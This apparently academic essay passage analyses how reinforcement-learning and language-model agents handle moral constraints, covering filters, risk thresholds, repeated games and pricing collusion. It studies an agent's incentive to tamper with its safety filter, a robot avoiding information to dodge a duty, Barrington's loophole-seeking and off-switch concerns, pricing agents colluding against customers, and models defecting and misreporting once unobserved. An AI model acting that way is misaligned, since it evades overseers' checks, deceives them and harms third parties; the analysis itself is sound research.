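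Even this design has a second, hidden reward. In the logic that Makarova and Abbas use, an agent's obligations are whatever holds when it acts optimally by some measure of value. Satisfying a constraint therefore means maximising the hidden reward first and the ordinary one second, as a lexicographic agent does. However, they suspect that no step-by-step reward can reproduce some of their formulas. We would then need another way to say which histories are best, and the obvious one is to use the formula itself, which would be circular in the same way as the Footian Procedure.

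### The Pac-Man agent that spares ghosts

A designer may not be able to write the constraint down. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) taught an agent a rule through examples alone. They chose the rule "don't eat ghosts" for the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for eating a ghost, which is possible briefly after swallowing a special pellet.

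They generated 100 demonstration games with a program that lost 1,000 points for every ghost it ate and made a random move 3% of the time, to imitate human error. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. The inferred reward included a heavy penalty for eating ghosts. An agent trained on this reward ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points on average. The most anyone can score without eating ghosts is 1,370. An agent trained on the game's own points averaged 1,676.

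A third program, the orchestrator, chose at each step which of the two agents would play. At moderate settings, the ghost-sparing agent played whenever a ghost was edible, and the points-maximising agent played the rest of the time. An observer could see which agent was playing at any moment.

The orchestrator learned this behavior from a weighted sum of the two rewards, although it resembles a filter that switches on when a violation becomes possible. When the weight on the learned reward was 0.215 or less, the system ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. Enough points can therefore outweigh the constraint. Counting only immediate rewards, a weight of 0.4 would no longer protect the ghosts if eating one earned more than about 620 points.

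Knoks and Slavkovik object that we have no principled basis for calling this agent's behaviour moral. They argue that we can call a policy morally right or wrong only if the system has a separate moral reward to judge it by. The reward learned from the demonstrations combines the penalty for eating ghosts and the points for dots and for winning into a single total, because the demonstrator was also trying to win.

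The criticism applies to what the agent optimises. We can still check its behaviour against a rule people have set, and Knoks and Slavkovik accept that compliance with stipulated norms is a clear criterion for calling behaviour moral. The Pac-Man agent does very well by that criterion. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes a later system that keeps the norms separate from the game's points. A program that reasons in deontic logic judges compliance, and the resulting "vegan" Pac-Man behaves like the earlier agent.

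### Respecting a constraint or lacking the option

If a filter keeps the delivery robot out of the garden and the robot otherwise maximises its return, does the robot respect the owner's refusal, or does it merely lack the option of ignoring it?

We can argue that the robot avoids the garden route only because the filter removes that option. The robot still estimates a higher return for that route and would take it as soon as somebody removed the filter. A prisoner doesn't respect his neighbours' property just because he can't leave his cell. Singh and colleagues similarly write that shielding leaves safety "in the machinery rather than the agent".

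If the robot can affect the filter, patience strengthens its incentive to escape the constraint, even though no amount of patience makes it cross while the filter is working. If the hedge already has a gap, free use of the garden is worth 6.7 parcels to the robot at γ = 0.99 and 66.7 at γ = 0.999, and it would give up as many as that to have the filter removed. The operator can also forbid tampering with the filter, but she then has to foresee every form the tampering might take.

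The opposite answer is that the filter is part of the agent. The robot includes both the program that estimates returns and the one that removes actions, and as a whole it never crosses for the sake of reward. On Nozick's view, a constraint is supposed to work this way, by limiting the options before anyone compares them. A decent person who needs money never considers robbing her neighbour, so she doesn't calculate how much she could get. We wouldn't say that this shows a lack of respect for him.

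But she could explain why she doesn't rob him, and she would see that the reason no longer applies if he gave her the money. A fixed list of forbidden actions contains no reasons. In the thesis about the bridge, the robot infers its duties from facts, which is meant to supply them. Someone on the bridge is a reason not to push, and someone in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. If the robot ignores a drowning person because it hasn't learned this reason, a human "moral judge" corrects it, and it adds the reason to its theory. The robot doesn't consider the parcel's value when working out these duties.

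Acting on reasons doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep a constraint. The two duties conflict if it can reach a drowning person only by pushing somebody else off the bridge. The robot then follows whichever duty it has learned to put first. The thesis suggests that a robot that puts rescue first, and so pushes, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many deontologists would say this robot has violated a constraint, even though it acted for a reason and not for a reward.

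## Constraints when violations are only probable

A filter can keep the delivery robot out of a garden because the garden has a fixed boundary. A constraint against injuring people is harder to apply because every trip along a pavement carries some risk of injury. Suppose the robot has a 0.001 chance of injuring a pedestrian on each delivery. If no number of parcels could justify an injury, may the robot make a single delivery? May it keep making deliveries indefinitely?

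### The continuity axiom

Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. If an agent's preferences satisfy the few axioms on which the theory rests, we can describe its choices by giving every outcome a finite value.

An absolute constraint conflicts with the continuity axiom described earlier, under which some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. If the outcomes are a delivered parcel, an undelivered parcel and an injured pedestrian, there must be some risk of injury at which setting out is exactly as good for the robot as staying in the shop. If that risk is one in 10,000, an injury is as bad as 9,999 deliveries are good, so under the theory the robot should injure someone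 if that would get 10,000 parcels delivered. A smaller risk only raises the number of parcels required. The theory therefore rules out lexical priority, provided each parcel is worth as much as the last.

We could try giving a death infinite negative value. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), describes a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have different chances of killing the patient: 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. Infinity multiplied by any of these is still infinity, so all three drugs come out equally bad and the doctor may give any of them.

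Dropping continuity and keeping the other axioms works better. Each outcome then gets a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order, as the lexicographic agents described earlier do. Under this rule, the doctor has to choose the third drug. But driving to the pharmacy to treat a friend's headache carries a tiny risk of killing somebody. Any difference in that risk outranks any number of headaches, so you would have to stay at home, and the robot would have to stay in the shop.

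### Three options and two skiers

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three things an absolutist could say about an act that has some probability of violating a constraint:

1. The act is wrong if there is any risk at all. But almost every act carries some risk. Anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make everything wrong.
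2. The act is wrong only if the violation is certain, and otherwise a large enough benefit can justify it. But almost nothing is certain, so the constraint would hardly ever apply.
3. The act is wrong if the probability exceeds some threshold. Below the threshold, a large enough benefit can justify it.

The third option is the most attractive. Its threshold is a probability, whereas the threshold constraints discussed earlier stop applying once the benefit is large enough. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the best-known objection to this option in 2006, with a case that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are going down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting its skier. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely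 forbids killing people who don't know what they are doing.

Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You ought to shoot the first skier, and you ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4%, so you ought not to shoot both.

Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two actions is right whether or not you do the other, then it should be right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb that is safe if you cut only one of two wires but explodes if you cut both, since cutting one wire is then right only if you leave the other alone. The skiers don't seem to be connected in this way.

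An absolutist could reply that the two shootings are connected, because shooting the first skier uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the threshold, they will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. If each jury must count the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises towards certainty with each trial. If each jury counts only its own, a defendant's fate may depend on how often the jurors have served before.

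Another absolutist reply applies the threshold to each potential victim separately, so that no one may face more than, say, a 10% risk of having their rights violated. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or have a computer destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million civilians. Each civilian in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city. The rule would also let the delivery robot work in a large town indefinitely. If the robot passes different people every day, no individual's risk need come near the threshold, even though the robot will almost certainly hurt somebody.

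### The same small risk, a thousand times

Suppose each step is one delivery and the threshold is 1%. The 0.1% risk of injury is a tenth of the threshold, so the robot may make the first delivery and, for the same reason, every later one. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one injury in n deliveries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Deliveries | Chance of at least one injury | Expected injuries | Expected injuries, discounted at γ = 0.99 |
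|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 0.100 |

The robot's cumulative probability of injuring someone passes the 1% threshold on its eleventh delivery, and over an endless future an injury is certain. The discounted expected number of injuries doesn't reflect this, because it can never exceed 0.001/(1−γ), which is 0.1 at γ = 0.99. If the operator capped that number at 0.1, the robot would comply forever while injuring someone about once every thousand deliveries. At γ = 0.999 the limit rises to 1, which is still finite.

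Discounting doesn't affect the decision about a single delivery, though, as long as the parcel and the possible injury fall on the same step, because γ then shrinks both equally. This is why Huemer's own solution, which abandons lexical priority, gives the same answer for one delivery as for a thousand. On his view, if a certain violation has some finite weight W against an act, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. If an injury weighs as much as 2,000 parcels, a 0.001 risk of injury weighs as much as two parcels, and the robot stays in. If an injury weighs only as much as 500, the risk weighs half a parcel, and the robot goes out every day. Huemer points out that W can be large enough for rights to give way only in extreme circumstances. But a finite weight is still a penalty, which a believer in absolute constraints was trying to avoid.

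She could instead limit the total risk over the robot's whole career. For a career of 1,000 deliveries, keeping the total to 1% means allowing about one in 100,000 per delivery, and a slower, better-built robot might manage that. Over an endless career, the permitted risks can add up to a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. Allowing 0.5% on the first delivery, 0.25% on the second and so on keeps the total under 1%, but by the tenth delivery the robot may take a risk of only about one in 100,000, and by the twentieth one in 100 million. If the permitted risks instead add up without limit and are independent, a violation is certain sooner or later. The total must be either finite or infinite, so anyone who defends absolute constraints over an endless future has to accept one of these results or explain why the total doesn't matter.

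### Leaving out remote possibilities

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends a threshold within a lexicographic theory. In his example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, and she believes that no amount of passenger enjoyment could justify a pedestrian's death. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.001 chance that pedestrians will be careless and more of them will die. Under Lee-Stronach's theory, she ignores any possibility that is much less probable than the most probable one, for example by odds of more than 99 to 1. She then adjusts the remaining probabilities, compares the options on safety, and uses enjoyment only to break ties.

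The robot's risk is also 0.001, so the robot can ignore it when deciding about a single delivery. For a decision about 1,000 deliveries, the chance of at least one injury is 63%, and the robot has to count it. Lee-Stronach responds to cases like the skiers by arguing that a moral theory must first specify how to describe the decision, including whether the relevant risk is to particular people or that anyone will be harmed. The rule then gives only one verdict, which removes the contradiction, but whether the robot has to count the risk depends entirely on the description chosen.

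Lee-Stronach also lets the threshold vary. The right threshold is the one that would work best as a general rule, judged by the same lexicographic standard. This helps an official with limited time, who may protect the public better if she doesn't investigate every far-fetched danger, but it doesn't obviously help the robot. Parcels matter only when choosing between equally safe thresholds, and a threshold that sends the robot out is less safe than one that keeps it in. Unless ignoring small risks makes the robot safer, its best threshold seems to be zero.

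Lee-Stronach's later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, directly addresses repeated risk, using the example of a society that can run a small risk every week of causing a child to be tortured. He proves that a theory with a fixed threshold on an act's own risk can't meet four modest conditions together: it must give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that aren't certain to violate a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts alike, whether we describe them one by one or as a sequence.

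Two rules satisfy his conditions. One is the plain lexicographic rule, which keeps the robot in the shop. The other limits the total value that lesser goods can add up to, and it needs no change to expected utility theory. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, also defend absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory.

To apply the second rule to the robot, suppose an injury counts for −10, the first delivery is worth 0.1, and each further delivery is worth 1% less than the one before. The total value of the deliveries never quite reaches 10, so no number of them justifies a certain injury. A 0.001 risk of injury on each delivery counts for −0.01, so the robot makes 230 deliveries and then stops for good, because the next would be worth less than 0.01. By then there is a 21% chance that it has injured someone. This is at least a definite answer between paralysis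 and certain harm. Awkwardly, the 231st customer's parcel counts for only a tenth as much as the first customer's, merely because others have already had theirs. Lee-Stronach justifies the discounting by saying that the moral value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong in the process. That explains why there should be a limit, but not why later customers should be the ones to go without.

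### Abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones

Smith also wants to ignore very small risks, but he argues that probability is the wrong measure because we can always divide an outcome into less probable ones. Suppose you give a friend a random pill from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches, and your rule is to ignore any outcome less probable than one in 5 million. The chance of giving your friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of giving any particular poisoned pill is one in 10 million, so if we list the poisoned pills separately, we may ignore them all. If we list the good pills separately too, we may ignore every possible outcome, and the rule can no longer tell us what to do.

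Smith therefore measures a risk by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need an explanation, such as brake failure or someone running into the road. Drawing a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. On this account, you may ignore the risk of the drive but not the risk of the pill. Defenders of continuity point out that people who would refuse a gamble between $10 and death will still cross a street to pick up $10. Smith replies that the two are not equivalent, since only the accident in the street would be abnormal.

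In Smith's system, whether the robot may go out depends on how an injury would come about. If its software picks a dangerous manoeuvre at random on one trip in 1,000, the robot may not go out even once. If an injury would take a freak brake failure, it may. But an injury on at least one delivery is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of the injuries that could occur. So if the robot may ignore the risk on each delivery, it may also ignore the combined risk, even though the probability of an injury is 63% over 1,000 deliveries and practically 1 over a million. Smith acknowledges that his account can class a highly probable outcome as negligible and calls this troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and adds that an agent may ignore such risks but doesn't have to.

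### One choice at a time

Tarsney tries to show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option is hard to defend on any theory.

In his example, you have tickets to a game, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house at the same time. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than either, and breaking one is worse than either. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting gives you a 50% chance of keeping a promise, which is worth more than 20. Going to the game also gives you a 50% chance of an outcome worth at least 20. But painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that, so painting dominates. If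 the chance that you promised is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, so neither dominates and going to the game is permissible.

A threshold of one half is lax for serious wrongs, since it would let a judge sentence a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum standard that absolutists can make stricter on other grounds.

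He proposes to handle the skiers case by assessing the risk of single choices only. A combination of choices is permissible if each of its parts is, so you may shoot both skiers. He bases this on the view that a deontologist shouldn't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, which is the time-relative position in the dispute about Alfred. On this proposal, the robot may make every delivery, since each carries a risk of only 0.001. The accumulated risk of 63% doesn't count because no single choice carries it.

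The operator does make such a decision, however, if she irrevocably releases the robot for 693 or more deliveries. That single choice has at least a 50% chance of leading to an injury, so she is not permitted to make it, although she is permitted to approve the same deliveries one by one. Tarsney accepts a similar result for the skiers, though he finds it extremely counterintuitive. You may kill both with one bullet if you could also have shot them separately, but not if you could only have shot them together.

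Tarsney defends it by showing what follows from the alternatives. Suppose an agent may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Then she may presumably do so 1,000 times in her life, with different people at risk each time. She may also take all these risks at once, by pressing 1,000 buttons or a master button that works them all. It is then hard to say why she may not press the master button if there are no other buttons, if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if she also knows who those ten are. In that last case, she kills ten known people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks an absolutist does best to reject the step at which 1,000 choices become one.

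### Rounding the expected number of violations

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes a rule for machines. The agent estimates the expected severity of each act's violations of duty, rounds the estimate to the nearest multiple of some unit, and picks the act with the lowest rounded estimate. It breaks ties by ordinary expected value. If each injury counts as 1 and the unit is 0.02, any estimate below 0.01 rounds to zero, so a robot may make a delivery that carries a 0.001 risk of injuring someone.

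Rounding the expected total differs from ignoring small probabilities, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting" (unrelated to γ). A 0.001 chance of injuring 100 people has an expected total of 0.1, which doesn't round to zero. A threshold on probability alone would treat it like a 0.001 chance of injuring one person. Rounding also works better when every option is dangerous. If one act is slightly riskier than another but would cure a billion headaches, their expected totals will usually round to the same number, so the choice can depend on the headaches.

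Barrington sees that an agent could split an act that is certain to kill someone into many acts, each with a small chance of causing the death. He suggests making the rounding finer once the agent has taken some risk, but doesn't say how much finer. If the robot's tolerance starts at 0.01 and falls by the amount of risk it has taken, it makes nine deliveries and then stops permanently. The robot keeps a running total of its risk, like the absolutist who says that shooting the first skier uses up most of the permitted risk. If its tolerance fell more slowly, it could make more deliveries.

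But the earlier dilemma applies to every such schedule. Either the tolerance shrinks until the robot can do almost nothing, or an injury eventually becomes certain. Huemer's complaint about juries also applies. A robot that has made nine harmless deliveries must stop, while an identical new one may start, so the operator could get round the rule by replacing the robot every nine trips, unless the record covered the whole fleet.

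### Barrington's case for absolutist AI

Barrington thinks absolute constraints would make advanced AI systems safer even if absolutism is false, and he gives four reasons. He doesn't argue that absolutism is the true moral theory.

If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely that something has gone wrong with its goals than that it has correctly worked out what its designers want. A ban on such acts will therefore improve its behaviour in nearly every case where the ban makes a difference.

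A constraint would also protect people from a system whose goals are accurate but unlimited. Barrington imagines beings that turn resources into happiness much more efficiently than humans do. A system that maximised well-being might replace us with them. A duty not to kill would protect us without requiring the system to believe anything false. Its designers could instead train it to believe that humans are worth more, but a capable learner may discover that this is false, or draw strange conclusions from it, such as that human DNA is what matters.

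The third reason is that Barrington's system can prefer that nobody presses its off switch, as long as it has a duty not to interfere. Some researchers have instead tried to make a system indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch, which is difficult to get exactly right. The fourth is that a system learning by trial and error can't safely try a catastrophic act even once. It loses little knowledge under an absolute ban, because such acts are hardly ever the best ones. Barrington concedes that a system will have a motive to look for loopholes, so all four reasons depend on stating the duties precisely and training them in successfully.

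In training, the designer would have to punish unacceptable risks even when they turn out well. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the system should lose reward for prescribing it even if the patient recovers. Alternatively, one module could maximise reward and another could veto its proposals, like the filters described earlier.

Critics may object that such a system is irrational. Barrington agrees that it breaks the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something whether or not a certain fact is true, you ought to do it even when you don't know if the fact is true. He gives the case of Ronnie, who is pointing a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers holds a bullet. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing will kill her, but not firing will cause many other deaths. If it is elsewhere, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie were certain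 that the bullet was in the first chamber, his duty not to kill would forbid him to fire, and if he were certain that it was elsewhere, he would have no reason to fire. But if a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he ought to fire because of the many lives at stake.

The usual argument against breaking such principles is that someone could exploit the agent by leading it through a series of choices to an outcome that is worse by its own standards. Barrington answers that an absolutist doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone, so an agent that accepts a worse outcome to keep its duty hasn't failed by its own standards. He also argues that training wouldn't push the agent towards maximising expected value if the reward itself penalises unacceptable risks.

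The answer is convincing when the agent gives something up for the sake of a duty. It is less convincing for Ronnie, who has a reason not to look in the chamber because he would refuse to fire no matter what he saw. The delivery robot could likewise have a reason to keep its camera off. With the camera on, it would sometimes see a pedestrian in its path and have to stop, whereas with the camera off, the risk is 0.001, which rounds to zero. Barrington's design offers some protection because the ordinary value that breaks ties also counts an injury as bad. The robot would therefore prefer not to look only if the value of the delivery outweighed the harm of the injury. That is unlikely for a parcel but not for a large enough reward, so the designer would need to add a further duty to look.

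## Repeated games, where patience supports keeping agreements

An agent that keeps meeting the same partners has a reason to treat them well even without penalties or filters. If it cheats them, they can stop cooperating, and it loses the reward their cooperation would have brought. The more weight it gives to later reward, the more that loss matters. This is the best argument that a long horizon makes an agent behave better.

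### The cost of breaking an agreement

Suppose two courier firms have agreed to forward parcels that reach the wrong depot. Every day, each firm either keeps the agreement or breaks it, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one firm's reward for the day.

| | The other firm keeps it | The other firm breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Break the agreement | T = 5 | P = 1 |

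On any single day, a firm does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other firm does. But if both break it, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call keeping the agreement "cooperating" and breaking it "defecting".

Now let the firms play every day for ever. The other firm follows a strategy that game theorists call grim: it cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for good. The first firm can reason as follows:

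1. If it always cooperates, it gets R every day, which is worth R/(1−γ).
2. If it defects today, it gets T today. From tomorrow the other firm always defects, so the best it can get is P every day. The total is worth T + γP/(1−γ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ). Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the rewards in the table, the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting 5.4.

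The earlier break-even rule applies here too. By keeping its agreement, the courier firm gives up 2 units of reward today (5 − 3) and gets 2 more on every later day (3 − 1). It keeps the agreement because the discounted later gains outweigh today's loss, which is also why the delivery robot went through the hedge.

Firms need more patience to keep an agreement when the punishment for breaking it is milder. A firm that plays tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies what its partner did the day before. If the partner defects once and then cooperates again, it gains 2 on the first day and loses 3 on the next, when the firm retaliates. The partner therefore benefits from defecting once unless 3γ is at least 2, which raises the threshold for γ to two thirds.

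### What patience makes possible

The folk theorem describes what patient players can sustain. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, state it in terms of subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone at any point in the game. If the players are patient enough, such an equilibrium can support any average rewards possible in the game that give each player at least what it could secure by itself. For the courier firms, that minimum is 1 per day.

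Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every γ, because if both firms always defect, neither can gain by changing its own strategy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that patient players will cooperate.

It also does not guarantee fairness. Suppose the first firm defects every second day while the second always cooperates, and any other departure ends cooperation for good. The first firm averages 4 per day and the second 1.5. Below a γ of about 0.84, the second firm would do better to defect on a day when the first was cooperating. Above that, it is patient enough to keep cooperating despite being exploited, because 1.5 per day is better than the 1 it would get after a breakdown.

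Cooperation also requires some trust, but a more patient firm needs less of it. Suppose a firm thinks its partner will either play grim or always defect. At γ = 0.5, the firm must be certain that its partner will play grim for cooperation to be worthwhile. At γ = 0.6, a 50% chance is enough, and at γ = 0.9, a 6% chance is enough. A patient firm risks little by cooperating on the first day, since it loses only 1 if its partner defects and may gain years of cooperation if its partner plays grim.

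### People in the laboratory

Experimenters can't make a game last forever, so they usually let chance decide after each round whether the same pair plays another. The probability of continuing then serves as γ, as it did for the robot whose motor might fail, but it doesn't measure how patient the players are.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, under 32 combinations of rewards and γ. Each person played several games with different partners. The table shows the estimated share of people who would cooperate in the first round of a game, for one set of rewards. With those rewards, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if γ is at least one third.

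| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly responded to γ, but experienced players responded strongly. About two thirds of the choices came from experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped run, but the main results hold when those experiments are excluded.

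Cooperation was more common above the threshold, but far from universal. By their fifteenth game, 53% of people cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17% where it couldn't. The rate was 63% in games where cooperating was also the better choice for someone who thought the other player equally likely to play grim or always defect. So players' doubts about each other explain some of the defection above the threshold.

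Cooperation depends on whether the end is uncertain as well as on the number of rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that could end at random after any round with games of a fixed, known length. People cooperated more when the end was random, even when the expected length was the same. People also punished defection, as the theory requires. Three strategies (permanent defection, grim and tit-for-tat) accounted for most of the play that researchers could classify, and in nearly all the games very few people cooperated unconditionally.

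### Language models in a donation game

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to γ in a similar way. Nine copies of a model played in pairs. In each pair, the donor could give up 1 unit so that the recipient gained 5, and each copy alternated between the two roles. No pair met twice, so a recipient could not reward or punish its donor directly. It could only post a public message about what the donor had done, which later donors could read.

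If one reported refusal ends all later donations to an agent, an agent that keeps donating can expect −1 now, 5 at the next step, −1 after that, and so on. The discounted total is (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), while refusing brings nothing from then on. Donating is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues used one value of γ below this threshold and two above it. The table gives the share of donors who cooperated.

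| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Cooperation rose with γ for most models, and o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode switched almost exactly as the theory predicts. The exceptions were GPT-4o Mini, which donated regardless of γ, and LLaMA 4 Maverick, which nearly stopped donating at γ = 0.5. Gemini's small differences could easily be chance, since each figure averages only five runs and Gemini's runs varied widely. All eight models are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

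The researchers stated the discount factor γ in the prompt. They also told each model that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that the game would continue indefinitely, although they stopped it after 36 rounds. The experiment therefore shows that several models can work out what a player with a given γ should do, and then do it. It doesn't show how patient the models are when the prompt doesn't specify γ, or what would have happened if their developers had trained them with a different γ.

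### The same patience keeps prices high

The courier firms' agreement was harmless, but the same calculation applies to a cartel. Suppose two firms sell identical products and share a monopoly profit of M per period by keeping their prices high. One of them could charge slightly less and take almost the whole of M for one period. The other would then cut its price to cost for good, leaving both with nothing. Putting T = M, R = M/2 and P = 0 into the formula gives

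γ ≥ (M − M/2)/(M − 0) = 1/2.

With n firms, each gets M/n and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/n, so larger cartels need more patient members. Ten firms, for example, would need a γ of at least 0.9.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that simple learning programs can reach such an arrangement by themselves. Each program estimated the discounted return from each of 15 prices, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. It chose prices at random early on, then increasingly picked the one with the highest estimate. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

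With two sellers and γ at 0.95, the programs' profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

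Less patient programs colluded less. At γ = 0.35, the profit gain had dropped to 16%, not much above the 12% that could result from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted one. The gain rose slightly at even lower values of γ, which the researchers attributed to γ also affecting how fast the programs learn. Because γ was part of the learning rule, this experiment is better evidence about agents trained to be patient than the donation game is. However, the programs typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn.

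Language models need far fewer rounds to reach collusive prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave pricing decisions to agents built on a DeepSeek reasoning model and stated each agent's discount factor γ in its prompt. Over ten runs, two agents with γ = 0.95 settled on prices 22% above the competitive level after about 195 rounds on average. Two myopic agents charged the competitive price. A patient agent paired with a myopic one ended up 10% above that price, although in theory collusion lasts only if both sellers are patient. With five patient sellers, the average price was only 3% above the competitive level, and no stable collusion emerged within 1,000 rounds.

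Sellers who collude are cooperating with each other, since each gives up a quick profit to keep their agreement. Their customers pay higher prices and have no move in the game that could punish the sellers. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the programs even punished price cuts, the one act that would have helped the customers. Patience helps agents uphold whatever norm their partners enforce, and that norm may require them to wrong someone else.

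### Keeping a norm without respecting it

A patient courier firm could keep its agreement for a century without giving the other firm's claims any weight. It complies because a breach would cost too much, not because it treats the agreement as a side constraint. The two attitudes lead to the same behaviour as long as partners notice and punish breaches, so we can tell them apart only when punishment fails.

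One such case is a breach that may stay secret. Keppo and colleagues derive the threshold for sellers who detect an undercutting rival only some of the time. In the notation used here, if partners notice a breach with probability q, and carry on as before when they don't, an agent keeps the agreement when

γ ≥ (T−R)/((T−R) + q(R−P)).

For the courier firms this simplifies to 1/(1+q).

| Chance that the partner notices | γ needed to deter the breach |
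|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 1% | just over 0.99 |
| 0% | no value below 1 |

One advantage of a long horizon is that patience can make up for very weak monitoring. At γ = 0.99, even a 2% chance of exposure deters the breach. But if the firm is sure that nobody will ever find out, it breaks the agreement at every discount factor below 1. An agent that treated the agreement as a constraint would still keep it.

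The language models in the donation game responded strongly to secrecy. When Zhu and colleagues removed the public messages but kept γ at 0.99, the four models they class as reasoning models never donated. GPT-4o Mini, which otherwise donated almost every time, donated only 36% of the time. In another version, where donors could also post reports about themselves, Qwen3-235B never donated and reported its own behaviour truthfully in only 36% of rounds. DeepSeek's reasoning mode always donated and always told the truth, but the recipient could still expose a lie.

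These results show that cooperation which looks like generosity can depend almost entirely on whether others can see it. They aren't evidence that the models would violate a constraint in secret, because refusing to donate breaks no promise and the prompt told the models to pursue only their own reward.

Some victims know which agent wronged them but can't reduce its later reward. In that case P equals R, the threshold rises to 1, and no discount factor below 1 deters the breach. The cartel's customers are in this position, and so is the garden owner if she can't get the robot banned from the street.

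Other people can step in on a victim's behalf, as later donors did in the donation game. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, emphasises that cooperation in a large group depends on what people can observe and which punishments they can carry out. Every victim in the donation game could speak publicly, but animals and people not yet born cannot. An agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment will therefore treat them well only if somebody else is watching and cares.

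In the last case, the courier firms know that their dealings will end after 100 days. On day 100 they have no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Since nothing they do on day 99 can change that, both defect on day 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. They defect throughout even at γ = 1. Unlike the delivery robot's short cut, which could increase its reward within a single hour's shift, cooperation that rests on this kind of punishment needs a future with no known end.

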